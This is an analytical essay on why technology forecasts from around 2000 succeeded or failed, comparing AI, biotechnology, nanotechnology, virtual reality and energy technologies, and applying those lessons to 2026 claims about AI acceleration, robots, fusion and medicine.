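Here f is the share of a project's total time or cost taken up by the step that improves, s is how many times faster or cheaper that step becomes, and S is how many times faster or cheaper the whole project becomes. If a step takes up 10% of a project's time and becomes 1,000 times faster, the whole project becomes only 1.11 times faster. If the step takes up 90%, the project becomes 9.9 times faster, and the unimproved 10% becomes the bottleneck. DNA sequencing was a small part of making a drug, so its steep fall in price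 did little to increase the number of new drugs.

It is hard to know f in advance, but a forecaster in 2000 could have estimated it by checking whether the desired result had improved as the measured quantity improved. Chess programs and speech recognisers had got better as computers got faster. But drug research had become less productive while laboratory methods improved, researchers could place single atoms but were no nearer to building an assembler, and better headsets had not saved their makers from bankruptcy.

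This check would have favoured AI, though less decisively than it seems now. Hanson's objection to Moravec still applied, because progress in chess and speech did not guarantee progress in common sense or mathematical proof. A fair answer for AI in 2000 would have been "partly", which was still better than the other three technologies deserved.

AI got the money it needed mainly because customers outside the field paid for its most important input. Gamers' purchases funded the graphics cards that made the 2012 image network possible, and no AI laboratory could have funded the chip industry by itself. Virtual reality had the same advantage, since phone makers paid for the development of small, sharp screens. It failed for lack of demand, because even when the screens were good enough, most people still preferred to use them in phones. Assemblers had no such help, because developing them offered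 no intermediate products that would pay for the next step.

AI differs from biotechnology most clearly in how fast and cheap its trials are. A researcher can train a small network overnight, measure its errors in minutes and try another idea in the morning. A drug company testing whether a treatment prevents heart attacks has to wait until enough patients in the trial have had one. If one idea in 500 works, a group that runs 1,000 trials a year will find about two good ideas a year, while a group that runs one trial a year will take about 500 years on average to find one.

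### Why momentum misled

Many forecasters around 2000 judged the technologies by how well they had recently done. For that reason, Bruns put nanotechnology ahead of AI, which was then at a low point. Government panels used their strongest language about biotechnology during the excitement over the genome.

The same habit shows up when forecasters grade their own work. In 1997 Andy Hines and two colleagues published 107 assumptions about the year 2025. In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, Hines (2009) assessed whether each was on course. He judged that virtual reality was "on track" to be commonplace in training and recreation. He gave the same rating to the forecasts that every disease would be traced to its links with the genome and that manufacturers would customise materials at the scale of atoms. But he judged that the forecast that machines would match or surpass human learning needed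 "a boost", because he doubted the word "surpass".

Hines was grading forecasts he had helped to write, and he acknowledged that some of the grades were close calls. He also saw that effective computer translation was near. But three years later the Toronto network won its contest, and by 2025 the only one of these four forecasts that Hines had marked down had progressed the most. Virtual reality was still used largely for gaming and professional training.

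Recent success is a poor guide to a technology's future, partly because it attracts money and attention that make the next obstacle easy to overlook. The genome project finished early and to wide praise, and few people outside medicine asked how long drug trials take. Recent failure can make forecasters too pessimistic. AI's failures before 2000 were little evidence of how programs that learn from examples would perform on fast computers, as a forecaster could have read in Moravec at the time.

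Momentum is different from a measured trend, though both involve looking at the recent past. The price of computing fell steadily through AI's good and bad years, whereas public excitement, government budgets and share prices rose and fell too irregularly to extrapolate.

### Solar power, nuclear power and fusion

Four cases can't establish a rule, especially when the person choosing the rule knows how they turned out and can pick one that happens to fit. Open Philanthropy describes the usual form of this error, in which people who believe in long-range forecasting list a few old predictions that look prescient, and skeptics list a few that failed.

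A rule that gives each technology a yes or a no at random has a 1 in 16 chance of giving AI a yes and the other three a no. Among eight such rules, there is about a 40% chance that at least one fits perfectly. Adding three more technologies lowers that chance to about 6%.

Forecasters discussed three energy technologies for just as long. All three share a market, and everyone wanted cheap electricity, so differences in demand can't explain their different results.

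| Question | Solar power | Nuclear power | Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a measured trend? | Yes, in the price of panels | Yes, in generating capacity until the 1980s | Yes, in plasma performance until the 1990s |
| Was the measured quantity the bottleneck? | Yes | No, building costs were | Only in part |
| Did each step earn money? | Yes, often with subsidies | Yes, but many later plants cost more than planned | No |
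| Were trials fast and cheap? | Yes | No | No |
| Was there a natural proof? | Yes, leaves | Yes, a prehistoric reactor in Gabon | Yes, the sun |
| Did it have momentum in 2000? | Little | No | No |
| **Result so far** | About 7% of world electricity | About 9%, down from 17% in 2000 | No commercial power |

Solar power is the closest parallel to AI. In 2000 it supplied less than a hundredth of one per cent of the world's electricity. But a panel that cost more than $100 for each watt in the mid-1970s, in today's money, cost about $5 by then. Its price had been falling by roughly 20% each time the total quantity ever made doubled. Capacity went from about one gigawatt in 2000 to more than 2,000 in 2024, which is 11 doublings. The rule predicts a price of:

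$5 × 0.8¹¹ = $0.43 a watt

The real price of solar modules fell below 30 cents per watt. Extending the past price curve would have underestimated the drop, but it would still have been far closer than the International Energy Agency's main scenarios, which underestimated solar growth year after year. Kurzweil also extended the curve, and this was one of his better forecasts.

Solar panels had buyers at every stage, first satellite builders who would pay almost anything, then owners of remote telephone masts and makers of pocket calculators, and later German householders whom the government paid generously for their electricity. The sales at each stage financed larger factories. Because panels are small and factories make millions of them, engineers could try a change and see the result within months.

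Nuclear power had a good trend and proof that it worked, but forecasters still overestimated its growth. Engineers had run a reactor in Chicago in 1942, and geologists found in 1972 that uranium in Gabon had sustained a natural chain reaction about two billion years ago. A 1967 forecast in Open Philanthropy's collection predicted that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. The figures must refer to nuclear power, because total capacity was already far higher. The six countries that made up the Community in 1967 had about 90,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000, a quarter of the forecast. Kahn and Wiener also suspected that utilities would widely build fast-breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use, in the 1980s and 1990s, but utilities built only a handful.

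Forecasters of nuclear power extrapolated from the growth in capacity when they should have looked at the cost of building each plant, which was also rising. In the United States, reactors finished in the 1980s cost several times as much as earlier ones of the same size. A reactor takes most of a decade to build, so engineers learn from few attempts, and regulators rightly limit how boldly they can experiment. South Korea kept costs much steadier by building similar designs repeatedly. Demand also grew more slowly than planners had assumed. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, found that most long-range forecasts of American energy use in 2000 were too high, partly because forecasters had not foreseen how much energy people would learn to save after the oil crises of the 1970s.

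Fusion, the joining of light atoms that powers the sun, is the hardest test of forecasting from measured trends. Physicists judge a fusion experiment by the product of the hot fuel's density, its temperature and how long it holds its heat. From about 1970 to the late 1990s, the best result rose about 10,000-fold, doubling roughly every two years, as fast as the number of transistors on a chip. In 1997 a European machine in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. Anyone who extended the trend would have expected a net gain within a few years.

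Progress on that type of machine then nearly stopped, because the next step required a reactor so large that only a consortium of governments could pay for it. That reactor, ITER in France, will not begin research until the 2030s. In 2022, American scientists using a different method got more energy out of fuel than their lasers put into it, but the lasers drew about 100 times as much electricity as the fusion released. Fusion had improved on an important measure for nearly 30 years, but nobody had earned the money to build the next machine.

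The questions about money and trials are ways of asking whether a trend will continue. Chip makers and panel makers could pay for each improvement with sales from the last one. Drug companies could too, but they learned slowly and their costs rose. Drexler's supporters and fusion scientists had nothing to sell along the way, so they depended on governments to pay for a long series of steps.

This reasoning isn't entirely hindsight, because Albright published the same idea in 2002, when AI was still out of fashion and solar power was negligible. Albright advised forecasters to look for technologies whose falling costs would let more people experiment. The three energy cases are still a weak test, because whoever fills in the table already knows the results. There is little room to argue over "Were trials fast and cheap?" but a great deal over "Was it the bottleneck?", the question on which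 Moravec and Lanier disagreed in 2000.

Forecasters who used the surviving questions to look for falling costs and quick experiments would also have missed an important kind of success, the discovery that depends on finding one effective molecule. In 2000, for example, drugs that imitate GLP-1 had no history of steeply falling costs and faced years of slow, expensive trials, yet they became the most profitable medicines of the 2020s.

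## What the record implies for claims made in 2026

Futurists' habit of betting on recent success counted against AI in 2000 but now works in its favour, because AI has more money and attention than any other technology. Its most confident backers may still be right, but they need better evidence than its popularity.

### Three positions

DeepMind's founders used to describe their plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, told the *Guardian* in August 2025 that the change brought by AI could be ten times as big as the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times as fast. Shimabukuro (2025) quotes him saying in April 2025 that human-level AI would arrive "in the next five to ten years", meaning 2030 to 2035. By October 2026, according to *The Free Press Journal*, he expected it within two to three years.

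Others expect an intelligence explosion. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and far surpasses people soon afterwards. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months.

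Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, call AI a "normal technology", by which they mean one comparable to electricity and the internet. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and reorganising work around those products, and they expect the last to take decades. That November they published a joint statement with Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors. Both sides agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet, and that a truly general AI deployed in the near future would not be a normal technology. They still disagreed about how likely such a deployment was.

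A third group thinks attention to AI has made people overlook another technology. Elon Musk said in 2025 that humanoid robots would eventually make up about 80% of Tesla's value. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the same year that quantum computing reminded him of AI in the 2010s. Fusion companies have already agreed to sell electricity from power stations they have not yet built.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

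The first position depends on AI speeding up its own development. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but the estimate looks imprecise. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR combined many test scores into an index, which has risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to the tests.

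METR had tried a different route in July, starting from Anthropic's report that its engineers were producing eight times as much code. METR (2026) pointed out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because researchers also do other things. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a standard economic model gives:

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times as much output per researcher

Tadepalli's formula for software progress, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55, turns this into a speed:

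2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8 times as fast, if the computing budget stays the same

That is close to METR's 1.9. But both figures are for the same company, the exponents are assumptions, and the calculation also assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI was writing most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities (The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026)).

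The two DeepMind statements can both be true. The article uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help can be important without speeding up progress. Drug companies kept adopting better laboratory methods and still got fewer drugs for each billion dollars they spent, and an AI company may similarly need AI's help just to maintain its earlier rate of progress.

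The gap between METR and DeepMind is harder to explain. The companies may really differ, or DeepMind may have assessed itself in a way that hid a speed-up. Anthropic's self-assessment was also open to question. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

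AI research does well on the questions that worked best for the four technologies, since experiments are quick and customers pay for each new model. The doubt is whether a bottleneck will slow progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration in the next year, but adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Choosing which research to pursue is not that kind of task.

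A steady speed-up also looks much like an explosion at first. If AI progress runs at twice its old rate, the next three years will bring six years' worth of progress. If the rate doubles every year, they will bring 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 years' worth. Hassabis's date could be right in either case, because nobody knows how much progress is still needed, but Kokotajlo's scenario needs something like yearly doubling. METR's index should show the difference by late 2027, because continued doubling would by then have raised the rate to about four times the old one.

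*DeepMind argues against the singularity* describes a 57-page paper by fourteen DeepMind researchers, including Shane Legg, who expect superintelligence to arrive through a series of breakthroughs rather than a single leap. They define superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people, and they concede that runaway acceleration "cannot be ruled out".

### Small effects on the economy

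Narayanan and Kapoor think the bottleneck is adoption, so the relevant evidence is what people do with AI. The best-known recent figure measures the effect of the data-centre boom instead, though it is easily misread as support for them. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate that building data centres had raised national output by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. Construction and the rise in share prices together were estimated to have raised output by 0.6% and cut unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

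Furman's 0.3% measures the effect of spending money on AI. He deliberately left out any gain from using it, so the figure would be about the same if the data centres were idle. On that gain, he offers only his impression that the signs of higher productivity are "debatable and not large".

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) apply the usual three tests of a general-purpose technology: whether it spreads widely, prompts inventions in other fields and keeps improving. AI appears to pass all three. Yet most firms use it lightly or not at all, and the economists think the recent rise in American productivity probably has older causes.

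That fits a normal technology well. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but the large gains came in the 1920s, after they rebuilt their factories around the motors. Anthropic's research supports another of Narayanan and Kapoor's points, that unreliable AI is hard to put to work. According to The Decoder, the company halved its forecast of AI's effect on productivity after counting how often Claude failed at real tasks.

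The same research gives some reason to doubt that AI will spread slowly. Anthropic estimates that use per person could even out across American states within two to five years, about ten times as fast as earlier economically important technologies spread. But asking a chatbot for help is much easier than rebuilding a factory, so similar rates of use across states needn't mean firms have changed how they work.

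Good economists have also underestimated technologies whose early effects were small. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) recalls Paul Krugman's 1998 forecast that by about 2005 the internet's effect on the economy would prove no greater than the fax machine's. Computers and networks were already helping to raise productivity when Krugman wrote this.

Revenue is a better early sign, because customers have to decide that AI is worth paying for. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate in 2026. Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year. Two more years at that rate would take it from $65 billion in September 2026 to $6.5 trillion, about a fifth of current US output. Threefold yearly growth over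 the same two years would take it to about $585 billion.

The first figure is the kind of extrapolation that Richard Jones called ludicrous when he applied it to the cost of drugs, so nobody should forecast it. But it means that by late 2028 either Anthropic's growth will have slowed sharply or AI will have changed the economy much faster than electricity did.

The weakest step in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is the comparison with earlier technologies. AI can already rewrite a company's software and draft new procedures, whereas an electric motor could not help redesign a factory. But people would still have to approve the changes, retrain and accept the blame for mistakes. If those steps take the most time, AI would speed up adoption only a little. As of 2026, the evidence outside software favours Narayanan and Kapoor, but it covers too few years to support their claim that adoption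 will take decades.

### Robots, quantum computers and fusion

Two studies have tried to compare technologies by a common measure before it was clear which would succeed. Avi Goldfarb, Bledi Taska and Florenta Teodoridis used online job advertisements. They reasoned that a general-purpose technology should appear in advertisements across many industries, and that employers should want people to do research with it as well as use it. Among the emerging technologies they compared, machine learning and related data skills looked most likely to qualify. They released the first version of their paper in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT, so its success could not have influenced that version.

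Their method relies on job advertisements, and employers advertise only for skills they can already use. It would probably have missed neural networks in 2000, and it is little help in judging a technology that is still in the laboratory.

In 2021, Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Christopher Magee instead used patents to estimate how fast technologies were improving. They divided nearly all US patents into 1,757 fields and estimated each field's rate from how central its patents were in the citation network. The estimates ranged from about 2% a year, for devices that remove hair and wrinkles, to more than 200% for some kinds of networked software. More than four-fifths of the fields were improving by less than 25% a year, compared with about 41% for Moore's law.

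These rates aren't enough to predict which technologies will succeed, but they help in assessing technologies made of several parts. A robot's software may improve many times faster than its hands, in which case the hands limit how fast the robot as a whole improves.

| Question | Humanoid robots | Quantum computers | Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the improving quantity the bottleneck? | Partly, since AI is improving faster than hands and reliability | Largely, since error rates and machine size both matter | Only in part |
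| Does each step earn money? | Some, mostly from simpler robots | Little | No, investors and governments pay |
| Are trials fast and cheap? | In simulation, but not in real homes | Moderately | No |
| Have buyers shown demand? | Yes, if the robot does the job | For a few specialised uses | Yes, for cheap electricity |

The most ambitious forecasts are for humanoid robots. The bank Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that there would be more than a billion by 2050. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 shipped in 2025. If each robot lasts ten years, keeping a billion in use requires making about 100 million a year. Shipments would have to double 13 times in 25 years, or grow about 43% a year. The world's solar capacity grew about 37% a year from 2000 to 2024, so growth near that rate is possible over such a long period. But solar is an imperfect comparison, because panels had useful niches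 from the start and do the same job on a roof as on a satellite.

A household robot has to work in a different kitchen in every house. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that robots still struggle in such unstructured settings, except for driverless cars, which have reached mass-scale deployment. That took about 20 years from the first successful desert race for robot cars in 2005, even though every car had the same few things to do. Better AI should shorten the wait for household robots, but their success would then be partly due to AI, so they would hardly be a competing technology.

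Pichai's comparison of quantum computing with early AI is partly right. A large enough quantum computer could break the encryption used in much of online banking. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and a colleague estimated that this would take 20 million qubits, the units in which a quantum computer stores information. In 2025 he cut the estimate to under a million, when the largest machines had about a thousand. The task got easier as researchers learned more, while the machines grew, as Yudkowsky had said would happen with AI. But quantum computers have few proven uses, whereas AI could be applied to thousands of other tasks. Governments are also already replacing the vulnerable encryption, which will make breaking it less valuable.

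People can at least check one fusion claim soon. In 2023 Helion agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion power from 2028. AI's demand for electricity has given fusion companies eager customers, but customers don't pay until the plant works, so investors still have to fund every experiment before then.

Batteries may be a better candidate than the other three for a technology that is underrated in 2026, as solar power was around 2000. BloombergNEF's surveys show that the price of a lithium-ion pack has fallen by more than 90% since 2010, after inflation. Sales of batteries for phones, then cars, then power grids have funded each step. Batteries are already a large industry, though, so they are underrated only compared with the excitement about the other three.

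### Cures and nanotechnology by way of AI

Hassabis said in April 2025 that AI might help end disease within about a decade. In autumn 2024, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years.

The bottleneck in medicine was choosing the right drug target and proving the choice in patients. AI has removed a related obstacle by predicting the shapes of proteins. Laboratories used to spend months or years working out each shape, which AlphaFold, a DeepMind program, can now predict. But a chemist who knows a protein's exact shape still doesn't know whether blocking it will help patients.

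There are early signs that AI can help with that too. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule for a drug against a disease that scars the lungs. In a 71-patient trial published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained some lung capacity while those on a placebo lost some. One small trial can't show whether AI chooses targets better than people do, and many drugs that looked good at this stage have failed later.

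Amodei argues that many clinical trials are slow because the drugs are mediocre, and a weak effect takes many patients to detect. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. But however well a drug works, a company has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000.

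A drug usually takes eight to ten years to get from its first human trial to approval, so most cures due by 2035 would need to be in trials by about 2027. Regulators moved much faster on the Covid-19 vaccines because of the pandemic, and doctors treated baby KJ within months because the treatment was for one patient who was likely to die. Collins's forecasts for 2020 had a similarly tight schedule and made no allowance for failures.

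Laboratory work is also slow for now. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less with experiments. Robotic laboratories may change this by running cheap tests all night. But they would speed up the tests that Scannell blames for misleading drug companies, so AI would also have to make those tests more accurate.

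Drexler's 1981 plan for molecular nanotechnology began with designing proteins, which AI programs now do routinely and better than expected. David Baker, who leads the best-known laboratory in the field, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design. Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 that the right 100K of data would bring nanotechnology overnight. If he was right that only the information was missing, AI of this kind could find it.

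The later steps look less promising. The physicist Richard Jones argues on Soft Machines that AI might deliver molecular nanotechnology quickly if politics was the only thing holding it back. If Drexler's supporters took the wrong lessons from biology, he thinks it is unclear whether AI will help. The Ottawa experiments suggest another possibility, that the chemistry can work but each reaction has to be discovered, tested and made reliable in a very cold vacuum. AI could propose the next tool and run the microscope, but if design took a third of the project's time and AI made it instantaneous, the project would be only 1.5 times as fast.

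In the 1990s Yudkowsky expected the first assembler to deliver nearly everything else within a year. People who say that AI will now deliver nanotechnology and cures sometimes reason the same way, with AI in place of the assembler. Their argument has better support, because AI exists and has already helped with particular steps in both fields. But it repeats the old mistake when they can't name the slow step or explain how AI would shorten it. Amodei names the slow step in medicine and gives a partial explanation. Few people try to do either for nanotechnology.

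### A wrong nanotechnology forecast as evidence about AI

By 2022 Yudkowsky was warning that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. In June of that year the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* that Yudkowsky's old forecasts should lower people's trust in his new ones. Garfinkel thought the 1999 forecast of disaster through nanotechnology was very similar to Yudkowsky's 2022 view of AI. In both cases Yudkowsky was far more certain than almost anyone else that a new technology would soon bring catastrophe.

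Garfinkel put the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-middle single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high. He objected to people adopting Yudkowsky's near-certainty out of deference to him. He thought Yudkowsky deserved no more deference on this question than anyone else who was clever and had thought about AI risk for a long time.

Critics replied that Yudkowsky had been about 20 in 1999, and that most people would look foolish if someone dug up what they believed at that age. He had also disowned the work, and his website asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. He had called his 2001 forecast of AI by about 2010 "only a guess" that depended on funding.

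Defenders of the essay answered that disowning a forecast doesn't remove it from someone's record. Evidence of having learned from it should restore trust, and Garfinkel had looked for an explanation from Yudkowsky of how the nanotechnology mistake had changed his approach to AI and found none. Yudkowsky had touched on the subject in 2021, when he wrote that almost nobody in 1999 put probabilities on such forecasts, and that he disliked people who used their own youthful errors to argue that nobody else could do better.

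The complaint about selection is the strongest of the three. Garfinkel admitted to choosing bad examples, and the effect can be large. If a careful forecaster blunders this badly once in 20 forecasts and a reckless one once in four, then finding a blunder in a single forecast picked at random raises the odds that the forecaster is reckless fivefold. But a critic who searches 40 forecasts for the worst will find a blunder 87% of the time if the forecaster is careful and almost always if the forecaster is reckless, so finding one is hardly evidence of recklessness.

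Garfinkel's best defence is that, by his account, the fear of nanotechnology was a substantial part of the reason for founding Yudkowsky's institute, not a stray remark among 40. Few people have more than one or two beliefs they would base their careers on, so Garfinkel had few to choose from.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, disagreed about what a record like this is for. He wrote that for people who break new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry", while cautious people look accurate because they never make large claims. He would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then still give his general view a lot of weight. In Ngo's example, Yudkowsky is 90% sure of some key claims and everyone else gives them 10%. Halving Yudkowsky's figure to 45% and giving it 30% of the weight produces:

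0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 ≈ 0.21

This is about twice the 10% that someone who ignored him would use, and Ngo thought a factor of two rarely changes a funding decision. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that the differences are often far larger. Someone who is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone should value preventing a pandemic from ending humanity at a ten-thousandth of what they otherwise would, while someone who puts the risk from AI below 50% would discount it by less than half.

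Ngo and Garfinkel were partly answering different questions, as Garfinkel said at the time. A person can have unusually good ideas and still estimate probabilities badly. The records of the other forecasters who bet on both technologies are inconclusive. Kurzweil's date for molecular nanotechnology was as wrong as Yudkowsky's, yet his date for AI still looks good.

A past forecast is most useful for judging later ones that rest on the same kind of reasoning. Yudkowsky expected one breakthrough in nanotechnology to bring all the others, and then expected the same of AI. That is a reason to doubt his claims about how suddenly AI will transform the world. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that a superintelligent machine with the wrong goals would be dangerous, because that claim has no date and does not depend on sudden change.

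### AI in 2026 and nanotechnology in 2000

*Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, an essay by a writer who studied nanotechnology in India in the early 2010s, compares the nanotechnology and AI booms. Both had a vivid picture of the future that politicians and investors could repeat, and both had forecasts of enormous markets. The essay's main point is that the field of nanotechnology did well even though its picture of the future, the assembler, proved wrong.

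That was possible because scientists could do useful work without building the machines in the picture, and companies could drop the word "nano" and sell the results as medicines or televisions. The government also paid modest sums for a long time without expecting a quick return. According to the essay, AI probably has none of these advantages. ChatGPT is both the demonstration that persuaded the public and the product, and the field's name is itself a promise that machines will think.

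The second doubt is overstated. People already used AI widely under other names in 2000, and programmers would still pay for software that writes code even if the public lost faith in thinking machines.

The comparison also breaks down on the central promise. In 2000 nobody could show a working part of a molecular assembler, but AI's backers promised machines that could do intellectual work, and such machines now prove theorems. The promise can still fail if the machines cost too much, are too unreliable or arrive later than predicted, but working examples already exist.

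A closer parallel is that the meaning of "AGI" may be broadening, as that of "nanotechnology" did, which lets people announce success without building the machine the word first described. Legg has said what his minimal and full versions of AGI require, but Jensen Huang gave no test with his September announcement. Anyone who scores the forecasts of 2026 in 25 years' time will need to know what each forecaster meant by the term.

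The scale of investment is different too. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, expects five large American technology companies to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, about 17 times what the US government has requested for its nanotechnology programme over 25 years. For the first time, these companies are investing more than their operations bring in, so they are relying more on borrowing and on partners. The whole American buildout would take about 3.6% of national output a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railway, electrification or telecommunications booms took.

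The nanotechnology programme could carry on despite being wrong about both the machine and the date, but companies building for AI could lose most of their money by being a few years early, even if they are right about the technology. By Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate, a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, of which roughly $27 billion is computing equipment. Nineteenth-century railways still carry trains, but companies write off AI chips over about five or six years. If demand for a campus came five years late, most of its computing equipment would be close to worthless by then.
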